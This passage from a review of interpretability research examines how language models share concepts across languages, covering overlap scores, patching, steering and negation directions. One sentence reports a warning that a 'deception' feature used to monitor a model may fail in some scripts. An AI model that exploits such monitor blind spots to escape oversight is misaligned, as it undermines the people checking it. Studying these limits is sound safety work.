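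For the first question, they used 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They compared the vectors at the last token of each sentence using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The vectors for translations were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers, and this was also true of BLOOM.

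The answer to the second question depended on the model. In the middle layers, the lens showed mostly English when Llama processed Chinese text and mostly Chinese when Baichuan-2 processed English text. In BLOOM no language stood out, and the nearest tokens were usually symbols with no clear meaning. A model can therefore represent translations similarly without going through any particular language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* supports this with models trained on controlled mixtures of languages, which formed shared representations even when the mixture had no English or no dominant language. The tendency of some models to "think in English" appears to come from their training data.

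Wu and colleagues took the term "hub" from a neuroscience theory that one brain region connects what we know through sight, hearing and language. They found signs of a similar arrangement beyond natural language. At a comma in a Python list, for example, the representation in Llama-2's middle layers was closer to the word "and" than to the next item. In a model that accepts images, the token nearest to a patch of plain colour was sometimes its name. These results make the comparison with Mentalese a little closer, since Fodor's inner code is supposed to serve perception and reasoning as well as speech. But a model could represent a list in many different ways and still show this closeness to "and".

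Subtracting a baseline for unrelated texts shows whether translations share something, but not how large that shared part is compared with the effects of surface form. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) compared the two directly. They wrote out 18 kinds of reasoning, such as syllogisms and causal chains, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, they measured how strongly similarity between items' activations correlated with having the same reasoning and with having the same form. The correlation with form peaked between 0.43 and 0.53, depending on the model. The correlation with reasoning peaked in the middle layers at only 0.10 to 0.20.

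Yuan and Su could still use the weaker signal to identify the kind of reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on activations from one form and tested it on another. It was right 33% of the time for the oldest model and up to 60% for the others, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Some of this success may come from names and numbers, because the same items appeared in every form.

### Shared neurons in successive models

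In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for sharing between languages in 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They counted neurons instead of features, treating each row or column of a model's parameter matrices as a neuron. They considered a neuron important for a language if removing it would noticeably change the model's output vector on all the sampled sentences in that language. The study is therefore partly an intervention, but it tests whether a neuron affects the output, not what the neuron represents.

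They called a neuron shared if it mattered for all six languages they tested (English, Chinese, French, German, Thai and Swahili). Neurons that mattered for a language but not for all six were called exclusive, so even a neuron that served every language except Thai counted as exclusive. Shared neurons made up roughly 0.3% of all neurons, and so did the exclusive neurons of each language.

Among models of similar size, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from one generation to the next, for example from Qwen1.5 to Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. It also rose with the models' scores on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92 within each series. Chen and colleagues switched off each group of neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In early models, a shared neuron was about as important as an exclusive one. In recent models such as Qwen2.5, the shared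 neurons were far more important, often by several orders of magnitude.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of abstract thought. Their measurements show that newer models depend more heavily on neurons shared between languages, but a neuron could be necessary in every language without representing a concept. It might mark the ends of sentences, for instance, or keep the activations within a normal range. Removing such a neuron would still damage predictions in all six languages.

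### Changing the script

If features represent meaning, changing a text's alphabet should have little effect on them. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by using software to convert Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters. In versions of Llama and Gemma, they compared the units (neurons or sparse autoencoder features) associated with each language in its native script and in Latin script. The overlap was typically below 0.3. The units for the converted text also had near-zero overlap with those for English, so sharing an alphabet with English was not enough to produce shared units. For Hindi, even leaving out the accents on the Latin letters produced a largely different set of units.

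Verma and colleagues found the same separation in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The models could translate the converted text reasonably well, so a failure to understand it doesn't explain the result. Verma and colleagues conclude that models do not converge on a fully abstract code across languages.

This conclusion is limited because the comparison included only units that are much more active in some languages than in others. A unit that is often active in Hindi and almost never elsewhere would qualify, but a unit for smallness that is equally active in every language would not. The result therefore concerns how models handle particular languages, and it doesn't rule out many shared units for meaning. It does suggest that an apparent unit for Hindi is often a unit for Hindi in its usual script. Shuffling the words within sentences had much less effect than changing the script.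 For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the overlap between units for normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7.

Serbian allows a cleaner test, because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and software can convert one into the other without losing anything. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in Serbian, English and Russian, and included all the features active at the last token whether or not they were specific to a language. These are the average overlaps across the layers of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google:

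| What changes | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | An English sentence and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

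The last two rows are the most important. Texts that shared only their meaning had three times the overlap of unrelated texts, and their overlap reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The first row is evidence in the other direction. The two Serbian texts differ only in their alphabet, but more than a quarter of the features active in either text were not active in both.

Karne's score for script is much higher than Verma and colleagues' scores, and there are at least two possible reasons. Unlike Verma and colleagues, Karne didn't select features for being specific to a language. Karne also points out that models are rarely exposed to romanised text of the kind Verma and colleagues generated, whereas both Serbian scripts occur naturally. Because the studies differ in both respects, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap in scores.

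### Whether feature labels hold in other languages

A model has too many features for people to label by hand, so a second language model usually writes the labels, such as "political leaders". Karne tested whether these labels stay accurate when the language changes. He took features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, kept those whose labels described content, and checked whether they were also active on the Serbian version.

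At layer 16 of 62, these features failed to respond to an English paraphrase 15% of the time and to the Serbian sentence 21% of the time. At layer 53, the miss rate was 7% for the English paraphrase but 30% for the Serbian sentence. The Serbian rate at that layer was 26% in Latin letters and 35% for the same sentences in Cyrillic. For example, one feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic.

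The order of the miss rates matches how common each kind of text probably is in training data. Russian accounts for 6–7% of web pages and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and Serbian websites use Latin letters more often than Cyrillic. The figures probably exaggerate the difference between languages, because Karne selected features that responded to English and Russian. The model may also represent the content with a related feature when the expected one is inactive. Even so, features can be multilingual to different degrees, and a feature's label doesn't show which languages it is unreliable in. Karne warns that a feature labelled "deception" might work well in English and miss the same content in Serbian Cyrillic, which would matter to anyone using it to monitor a model.

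### Who did what to whom

The overlap score compares only lists of active features, which can leave out who does what to whom. If a model has one feature each for John, loving and Mary, then "John loves Mary" and the French "Marie aime Jean" ("Mary loves John") have an overlap of 3/3 = 1, the same as for a correct translation.

The score could detect the difference if features were specific to roles. "John loves Mary" would activate *John as agent*, *loves* and *Mary as patient*, while "Marie aime Jean" would activate *Mary as agent*, *loves* and *John as patient*. The sentences would share one of five features, an overlap of 0.2, and a correct translation would still score 1. But as Fodor and Pylyshyn objected, such features don't explain recombination. A model that had learned *John as agent* but not *John as patient* could still score 1 on translations of every sentence in which John is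 the agent.

Some features do seem to depend on role. *From Correlation to Cause (2026)* describes a sparse autoencoder trained on sentences in which one person gives something to another. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was much more active when that person was the recipient than when they were the giver. However, the activations were recorded just as the model was about to name the recipient, so the feature for Mary as recipient may only be a feature for saying "Mary".

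Comparing whole vectors avoids reducing a text to a list of features, but the comparison may still barely reflect who did what to whom. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that means the same ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a reversed version ("the author saved the lawyer"). People judged the passive version to be more similar to the original, but in all four language models tested, the vector for the reversed version was more similar. In a second experiment, with sentences in 12 different constructions, a classifier found little information about these roles in the models' hidden units, although some attention heads in BERT, the oldest model, captured it. The four models date from 2018 to 2023, so newer ones might do better, and all the sentences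 were in English.

Wu and colleagues obtained a more positive result with an easier comparison. They paired sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation that lists the seller, the recipient and the thing sold. They also made an incorrect version of the notation by swapping the two names. In most of their models, the sentence's vector was closer to the vector for the correct notation than to the one for the swapped version, so the vectors contained some information about roles. The comparison by Denning and colleagues was harder because it set roles against grammatical form, which had the larger effect.

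BLOOM, whose representations of translations were similar without any dominant language, was the exception in Wu and colleagues' test and did little better than chance. It may have been poor at reading the notation, but its results illustrate how a model could share content between languages while representing little about how that content fits together.

Role-specific features might also have structure that counting them does not show. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" in six models. They gave each word one vector and each role another, combined them by Smolensky's method, and used the results to build features for pairs such as *actor as subject*. These features reproduced 96% of the variation in the models' activations on average, nearly as much as features from ordinary sparse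 autoencoders. *Actor as subject* and *actor as object* can therefore be separate entries in a dictionary and still have directions built from the same vector for *actor*. The test was simple, since the subject always came first and the object last. The overlap score does not compare the directions of features, so researchers have to do that separately to find such a relationship.

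## Experiments that alter shared concepts and output language

Interventions can show whether a model uses the representations it shares between languages, because different accounts of the sharing predict different outputs. If one part of the model's state represents the concept of a lemon and a separate part represents the instruction to answer in Chinese, replacing the lemon concept with the concept of a book should produce the Chinese word for "book". If the model has only separate French and Chinese representations of a lemon, with no concept common to both, changing the concept should also disturb the output language.

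### Moving a concept into another translation

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31). Their prompts gave five examples of single-word translations and then a new word to translate. For instance, one prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the residual stream at the last position of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers.

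When Dumas and colleagues copied a layer before layer 12, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". Copying a layer between 12 and 16 produced "limone", Italian for "lemon", and copying later layers produced "libro", Italian for "book". The last position therefore carries the output language first and the concept a few layers later. This order may depend on the task, since they mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the reverse.

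These results allow two explanations. The model may have one representation of a book that it can express in any language. Or it may have a separate representation for each language and a way of translating between each pair. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues recorded the state at the word for "book" in prompts with five different input languages, averaged the five states, and put the average in place of "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. Suppose that each state is the sum of a concept vector c and a language vector l. Then the average is

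[(c + l₁) + (c + l₂) + … + (c + l₅)] ÷ 5 = c + (l₁ + l₂ + … + l₅) ÷ 5

and the concept survives intact. If each language had its own unrelated vector for a book, the average would be a blend that the model had never learned to translate.

The average worked better than a state from a single language, making the Chinese word for "book" more probable. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages. Dumas and colleagues compare this mixing to a majority vote, in which the errors of individual languages cancel out. Five other models improved in the same way, including Aya 23, which was trained to be multilingual. The first model could also write definitions from an averaged state, and these were about as close to a dictionary's as the definitions it wrote from the word itself, or closer.

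This is much better evidence for shared concepts than an overlap score, because the model has to use the averaged state to answer. But the concepts were very simple, such as a book or a lemon, and most languages have words for them. Dumas and colleagues did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Averaging would also succeed if the five states were close together but not identical, so the states could still differ in what each language adds to a concept.

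Swapping one concept for another while keeping the output language is weak evidence that the model has discrete constituents. A one-word translation contains only one concept, so the experiment can't test whether the swap leaves the rest of a thought unchanged.

### Editing number, tense and gender

Languages also share grammatical properties. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of these properties in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Using sentences in 23 languages, they trained a classifier on middle-layer activations for each property in each language, such as past tense in German. They identified the 32 sparse autoencoder features that most influenced each classifier. For some properties, the overlap in these features between languages reached 50%. One feature was among the most influential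 in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

When Brinkmann and colleagues zeroed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the Llama classifiers' average performance fell to 61%, near chance. Zeroing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. This test is weaker than it looks, because they chose the features for their influence on the same classifiers they then tested. The test also shows only what information the activations contain, not how the model uses it. They noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had less effect on the text the model wrote.

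Their translation test is more informative. Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while the researchers held a single feature at an artificial value. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other properties, but for some properties, changing one feature was often not enough. The researchers also had to tune the value for each property and language, and values far above the natural range sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

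The gender feature illustrates that a code shared across languages need not be a code for thought. The word for "table" is feminine in French and masculine in German, but French and German speakers don't believe different things about tables. A feature for feminine gender that works in both languages carries information about words, and Mentalese would not need it. Models therefore use some of the same machinery to process different languages, and a feature that is active in many languages may belong to this machinery instead of representing what a sentence is about.

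### Whether models choose their words in English

Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that the common medium inside a model consists of concepts rather than English words, though it is probably biased towards English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the stronger claim that models choose important words in a space closest to English, whatever language they are reading or writing.

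Schut and colleagues had four open models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to see whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalent appeared before the articles "le" and "du". In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27b, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya-23-35B. By the researchers' count, the developers had trained these models on one, five, eight and 23 languages respectively, so the more multilingual models relied less on English.

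Because the logit lens gives only a partial view of a state, Schut and colleagues also steered the models. To steer toward love, for example, they subtracted the model's state for "hate" from its state for "love" and added the difference while the model was writing. They tested 72 target words and counted a success if the word appeared in a coherent sentence. English vectors worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They reason that in a language-neutral space, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

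A neutral space doesn't quite imply this. A steering vector is only an estimate, and a model that has read far more English may represent English sentences with less noise. English would then give the best estimate of a direction that belongs to no language. Dumas and colleagues got better results by averaging across several languages than by using one, which suggests that there is noise of this kind.

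Schut and colleagues' own experiment with facts also indicates a large shared component. They mixed a model's state for "the capital of Canada is" with its state for the same phrase in another language. If both states contain a common part o for Ottawa, along with a part e for English or d for Dutch, then a mixture in any proportion α still contains the whole of o:

α(o + d) + (1 − α)(o + e) = o + αd + (1 − α)e

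The model generally answered correctly about as often with the mixtures as with each language separately. The proportion of each language affected which one the model answered in, and the model tended to favour English.

### The order in which language and content take effect

If the tendency towards English is separate from the content of a sentence, the two might take effect at different layers. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model. They selected passages that the model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the state at the last position of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, again one layer at a time.

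An improvement could come from the passage's content or just from the instruction to write in English. To separate these, Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiment with the state from a different passage and with an average over many passages, neither of which can supply the right content.

Copying a state from a prompt that asked for English had little effect before layer 15. It improved the output's similarity to the correct English translation by 8 points out of 100 at layer 15 and by 28.5 at layer 16. Copying the state from the wrong passage gave almost exactly the same improvement, so at this stage the patch supplied the language but no content.

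Content took effect at layer 17. To isolate its effect, Qian and Scherrer used pairs of prompts that asked for the same output language. Patching in the matching state at that layer improved the translation by 1.8 points, while a state from the wrong passage made it 2.4 points worse. The result was clearer on a multiple-choice reading test, which used questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Patching in the matching state gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With a state from a different question, accuracy levelled off at 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

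Output languages other than English mostly took effect between layers 22 and 24, and less reliably. Patching changed the output from Khmer to Chinese in 44% of cases, but from Ukrainian to Russian in only 8%. Two other models gave the same order. These are the layers at which each signal began to take effect:

| Model | Number of layers | English | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
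| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the changes were gradual, so the boundary between English and content is less sharp than the table suggests.

Qian and Scherrer call the early signal a default to English. The patches show only that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for another language, because the states that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English. The claim that the model starts with English and switches to Chinese later also relies on logit lens results from unpatched runs.

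The late appearance of other languages seems to conflict with Dumas and colleagues' result, in which the last position already carried Italian at layer 12, before it carried the concept. The results may differ because Dumas and colleagues looked only at the next word, whereas Qian and Scherrer let the model write a whole passage. The name of the original output language was still in the prompt, and the model could read it again as it wrote each word. A patch could therefore fail to change the language of the passage even if the patched state contained the new language. Qian and Scherrer warn that a failed patch doesn't prove that a signal is absent.

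### Training a model without English

Patching can't show whether a shared space depends on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* addresses this question by changing the training data. The team trained four 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, depending on the model. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

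They then scored every feature by how evenly its activity was spread across languages. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a feature's active passages that are in each of five languages, the score is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) ÷ log 5

A feature that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1, one that is active equally often in only two scores log 2 ÷ log 5, or about 0.43, and one that is active in a single language scores 0.

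The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end, whatever the share of English. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. Four-layer models did not show this pattern, so this kind of sharing may require a deeper model. The score has the same weakness as the overlap score, since a feature for full stops would count as highly multilingual.

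The team also tested the late layers by zeroing the features for one output language and adding those for another. This made the right word in the new language much more likely, but making it the model's first choice usually took further adjustments. English had some special status where it was common, as the overlap between its late features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as its share of the training text grew. These models were small, with at most 178 million parameters, but a version of Llama with about a billion parameters had a similar pattern of sharing across its layers.

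### English, neutral, or neutral with an English default

The evidence fits a largely neutral shared inner code with an English default better than one that is perfectly neutral or has to be English. If the code had to be English, a model that had never read English could not have one, and articles and prepositions would presumably pass through English as often as nouns do. A perfectly neutral code would give English no advantage, but English words often appear early, and a request for English takes effect before requests for other languages.

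The averaging experiment can't distinguish an English code from a neutral one. If Llama converted every word into English, prompts in five languages would all lead to the English concept of a book, and their average would work just as well. Results from models trained without English are stronger evidence for neutrality, but those models are much smaller, and a large model trained mostly on English may have learned a different solution.

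A sharper test would use distinctions that English lacks. French and Spanish have one verb for knowing a fact ("savoir", "saber") and another for knowing a person ("connaître", "conocer"), while English uses "know" for both. A model whose inner code was English would tend to lose this distinction when translating from French to Spanish, unless the context restored it. A model with a language-neutral code could keep it, even if the logit lens showed "know" in the middle layers.

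### Whether features are the model's own parts

Unlike copying a whole state, editing a feature requires a theory of what the state contains, because the feature comes from a separately trained dictionary that may not divide up the activations the way the model does.

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features that recur across languages do the same job in each. The researchers looked for features that make Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 begin a translation. Their four initial settings varied the language of the instructions, the source text and the translation, and one setting used only Chinese and Japanese. In each model, 22 features were regularly active in all four settings. The researchers then doubled each feature's activity or set it to zero. A feature that starts translations should improve the results when doubled and harm them when zeroed.

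One feature in each model clearly did this. In Gemma 2, doubling it raised a standard translation quality score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four settings, and also helped in all 19 further settings tested. The feature affected whether the model translated at all more than which words it chose. When Gemma 2 was supposed to translate English into Chinese, it failed to produce a translation 36% of the time. The failure rate fell to 22% with the feature doubled and rose to 53% with it zeroed. With the feature zeroed, the model often commented on the text in English instead.

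Nguyen and colleagues conclude that recurrence overstates how far a feature's causal role transfers between languages. But their results for Gemma 3 are less clear-cut than "one in 22" suggests. Six other features had weaker versions of the expected effects in all four settings. Zeroing another lowered translation quality by 10 to 20 points in every setting, but doubling it also did harm, so the model apparently depends on that feature, though not as a switch for translation. They also changed only one feature at a time, so features that share a function could each have seemed unimportant. Still, overlap scores count every active feature equally, and most recurring features made little difference to this task.

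Qian and Scherrer found the reverse, a strong effect that the features failed to capture. At the layer where English took effect, copying an entire state or adding an average difference between states changed 76–97% of outputs to English. Editing the features associated with each language left the share at its baseline of 0–5%. The 50 best features accounted for 80% of the difference between the states at layer 13 but only 48% at layer 15, where the effect was beginning. This feature dictionary missed much of what the model used to select English, though a better one might capture more.

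*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 studies, brings together problems of this kind. A feature can have a convincing description without being part of the model's computation. In several tests, automated interpretability scores were similar for trained networks and networks with random weights. Features are also not always the best way to control a model. In one comparison of methods for setting the output language, a method based on differences between whole states scored 84.5 and a similar method based on features scored 42.3, although the two used different layers.

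Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe how an edit can succeed without revealing how the model normally works. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but is normally zero. The state is (1, 0) when the concept is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent. A researcher who believes the direction (1, 1) represents the concept replaces the part of (−1, 0) that lies along this direction with the corresponding part of (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The output changes, but only because the edit set the second number to 1, which never happens when the model runs normally. Copying a whole state from a real run avoids this error, since it would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, but a whole state may carry many kinds of information at once.

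One response is to study neurons, which exist in the network regardless of the method researchers use. Lindsey and colleagues preferred features because a single neuron seems to perform many unrelated functions, but work from late 2026 disputes this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimates that about 90% of these units in Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate depends on what counts as one job, including whether responding to similar idioms in two languages counts as one or two.

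Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic), studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Part 2*, they found that individual neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods, so successful steering is not special evidence that a learned dictionary has found the right parts.

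If neurons do have such clear functions, this weakens one reason for denying that language models compute over symbols, because Chalmers's argument relies on a network's units meaning little or nothing by themselves. But even a network of readable neurons may need very many of them at each step. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token for 23 open models to predict text almost as well as before. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

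A neuron with a single function may represent a word rather than a concept. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It affects the output in the same way in both cases, but the program and the evangelist share only a name. A language of thought needs a constituent that stands for a particular John to represent the thought that John loves Mary.

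## Experiments on operations, roles and negation

Replacing "lemon" with "book" changes one concept in a one-word translation. A grammar also needs concepts that act on one another, as "opposite" acts on "small" or "not" acts on a whole statement, and a record of which acts on which. The best-known experiment on this uses the French sentence about the opposite of "petit" and its English and Chinese counterparts.

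### Three swaps in one sentence

Lindsey and colleagues divided the task into an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and a language. They then tried to change each one in Claude 3.5 Haiku without changing the other two.

To change the operation, the researchers gave the model an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small". At the final position, they found a group of synonym features in the same middle layers as the antonym features. They suppressed the antonym features in all three languages and substituted the synonym features from the English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The features that promote words for "large" became less active, while features earlier in the computation stayed the same.

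To change the operand, the researchers replaced the early size features at the word "small", "petit" or "小" with heat features from an English prompt containing "hot". In each language, the model answered with an opposite of "hot".

To change the language, they replaced the early features that detect the prompt's language with those for another language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

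These results would be surprising if the model had memorised a separate answer for each question in each language, because synonym features from an English prompt would then have nothing to act on in a Chinese one. If the parts are reusable, the model can combine two operations, two operands and three languages to handle twelve different questions. But Lindsey and colleagues changed only one part at a time, so they did not test combinations that would have required two swaps, such as a synonym of "hot".

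For the operation swap, the researchers also had to set the synonym features unnaturally high, to about six times their strength in the original synonym prompt. The answer began to change at about four times that strength. The features may therefore capture only part of what normally makes the model look for a synonym. However, the answer changed at nearly the same strength in each language, as one would expect if the model uses the same operation for all three prompts. It does not use the operation in exactly the same way each time, since only 10 of the 27 multilingual features were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

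More seriously, the method can't trace the attention step through which "opposite" acts on "small". The swaps show that the operation and the operand are separable, but not how the model combines them.

The task also doesn't require the model to keep track of order. "Anna's mother's father" and "Anna's father's mother" contain the same concepts but refer to different people. To answer questions about both, a model would have to apply *mother* and *father* in the right order. Swapping those two operations inside the model, in several languages, would be a better test of grammar than swapping "small" and "hot".

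Arithmetic comes closer to this, since the result of one operation can be the input to another. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for (4 + 5) × 3, features for "4 + 5" promoted the answer "9". Other features indicated that the calculation was unfinished, and the model used the 9 to get 27.

The same study shows that an operation can be widely reusable without being general. One feature became active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model apparently added 36 to 1959 to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model was thus using an addition fact in a context without a plus sign. But it had separate features for different pairs of digits, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn's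 network needed a new connection for each new pair of propositions. A table of such features could cover all pairs of single digits but not all pairs of sentences.

### Adding and removing "not"

Negation is a better candidate for a general operator because it applies to statements on any subject. Languages mark it differently. English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, and Vietnamese puts "không" before the verb.

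*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models nevertheless represent negation in a shared way across languages. (Giang Son Nguyen also led the study of recurring translation features.) The team used six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and wrote 350 pairs of sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether they were negated, as with "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight".

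They used 150 of the pairs to calculate a direction for negation:

d = average of (state for the negative sentence − state for the positive sentence)

If the state for a positive sentence is s and negation adds n, each subtraction cancels what the two sentences have in common and leaves (s + n) − s = n. The researchers then asked the models to translate new sentences, adding a multiple of d to the states at the source words to insert a negation or subtracting it to remove one. They counted a translation as a success only if it changed polarity, was in the right language, wasn't garbled and kept the rest of the content.

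A direction calculated from English sentences added a negation in 48–100% of cases and removed one in 77–99%, depending on the model and which of the four languages was tested. Random directions almost never did either. The test sentences had different predicates from those used to calculate the direction, so its effect was not tied to particular verbs.

The negation directions transferred less reliably between languages in some cases. The direction derived from French sentences added negation to Vietnamese ones only 45–81% of the time, and in Llama 3.1 8B it removed negation from English sentences only 43% of the time. The directions for different languages were similar but not identical, with cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.82.

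Nguyen and colleagues also tried single sparse autoencoder features in three of the models. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, one feature was enough to add or remove negation at least 91% of the time in each of the four languages. The Llama feature was weaker, especially in Vietnamese. The English-derived directions and features also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. They worked on longer, more natural sentences too, but adding negation to these was often harder in Llama.

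This is stronger evidence than Brinkmann and colleagues found for negation. In their study, negative polarity was one of the few grammatical properties for which Llama and Aya differed noticeably in how much the languages shared. Nguyen and colleagues describe the sharing for negation as weak. But Brinkmann and colleagues compared lists of influential features and did not try to steer negation. Two languages could have different features on their lists and still have similar overall directions for negation.

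The study's main limitation is its translation task, which requires preserving "not" but doesn't require drawing any conclusions from it. It also covered only source sentences with an explicit negative word, so its results may not extend to verbs such as "fail" and "lack".

### "Not all" and "all not"

An operator needs a scope, which is the part of a sentence it applies to. Suppose that three students took an exam. "Not all of them passed" means that at least one failed, while "all of them did not pass", in the sense intended here, means that none passed. In logical notation, where S means "is a student" and P means "passed":

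not all: ¬∀x(S(x) → P(x))

all not: ∀x(S(x) → ¬P(x))

The symbol ¬ means "not", and ∀x means "for every x". Both formulas contain the same symbols, but ¬ applies to the whole statement in one and only to the passing in the other. The difference affects which statements are true:

| Students who passed | "Not all passed" | "All did not pass" |
|---|---|---|
| None | True | True |
| One or two | True | False |
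| Three | False | False |

English often blurs the distinction between "not all" and "all not". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) translates "Every man didn't win" into a formula meaning that no man won, but many speakers would also use the sentence to mean that not every man won. Chinese can distinguish the two by word order alone, with "不都" for "not all" and "都不" for "all not".

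Removing a negation can't show that a model represents its scope. Deleting "not" from either statement about the students gives "all of them passed", so a model could do this perfectly without recording which statement it started from. Adding "not" is a harder test because it can go in two places. But a check for whether the translation contains a negation would accept either place, and the sentence pairs in the negation study were not designed to contrast them. For the longer sentences, the researchers also marked the words of the main clause and changed the states only there, so they, rather than the model, chose which clause to negate.

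*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) leaves open how well models handle the scope of negation, because it accepts only test items in which the negation covers the entire proposition. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tests scope more directly. After seeing examples, the models could identify negation words and their scope to some extent, but their performance depended on the answer format. The researchers also looked for function vectors, which are directions that are calculated from examples of a task and make a model perform it. They could construct these for finding the negation word, but had more difficulty doing so for finding its scope.

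*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) gives some evidence of how a model might connect "not" to a particular concept. It examined English prompts in which something is "not Y", where Y is a concept such as *amphibian*. Attention carried information about "not" to the position of Y, and the model built a combined representation of "not Y". Later layers used this representation to promote answers that fit. The models still often answered negative prompts incorrectly, but this kind of mechanism could in principle handle the scope of "not".

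A direct test of scope would compare "not all of them passed" with "all of them did not pass". If the mechanism tracks scope, the model should combine "not" with "all" in the first sentence and with "pass" in the second. Researchers could then swap the model's internal states for these combinations and check whether its answer to "Did anyone pass?" changes. Inserting the English states while the model processes the Chinese versions would show whether the two languages share a representation of scope as well as a signal for "not".

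### Which attribute belongs to whom

A model that reads "Alice is friendly and Bob is tall" must not only represent four items but also record which belong together. In *How do language models bind entities in context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that models do this with vectors they called binding identifiers. A model adds one identifier to both members of a pair and a different one to both members of the next:

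Alice + k₁, friendly + k₁

Bob + k₂, tall + k₂

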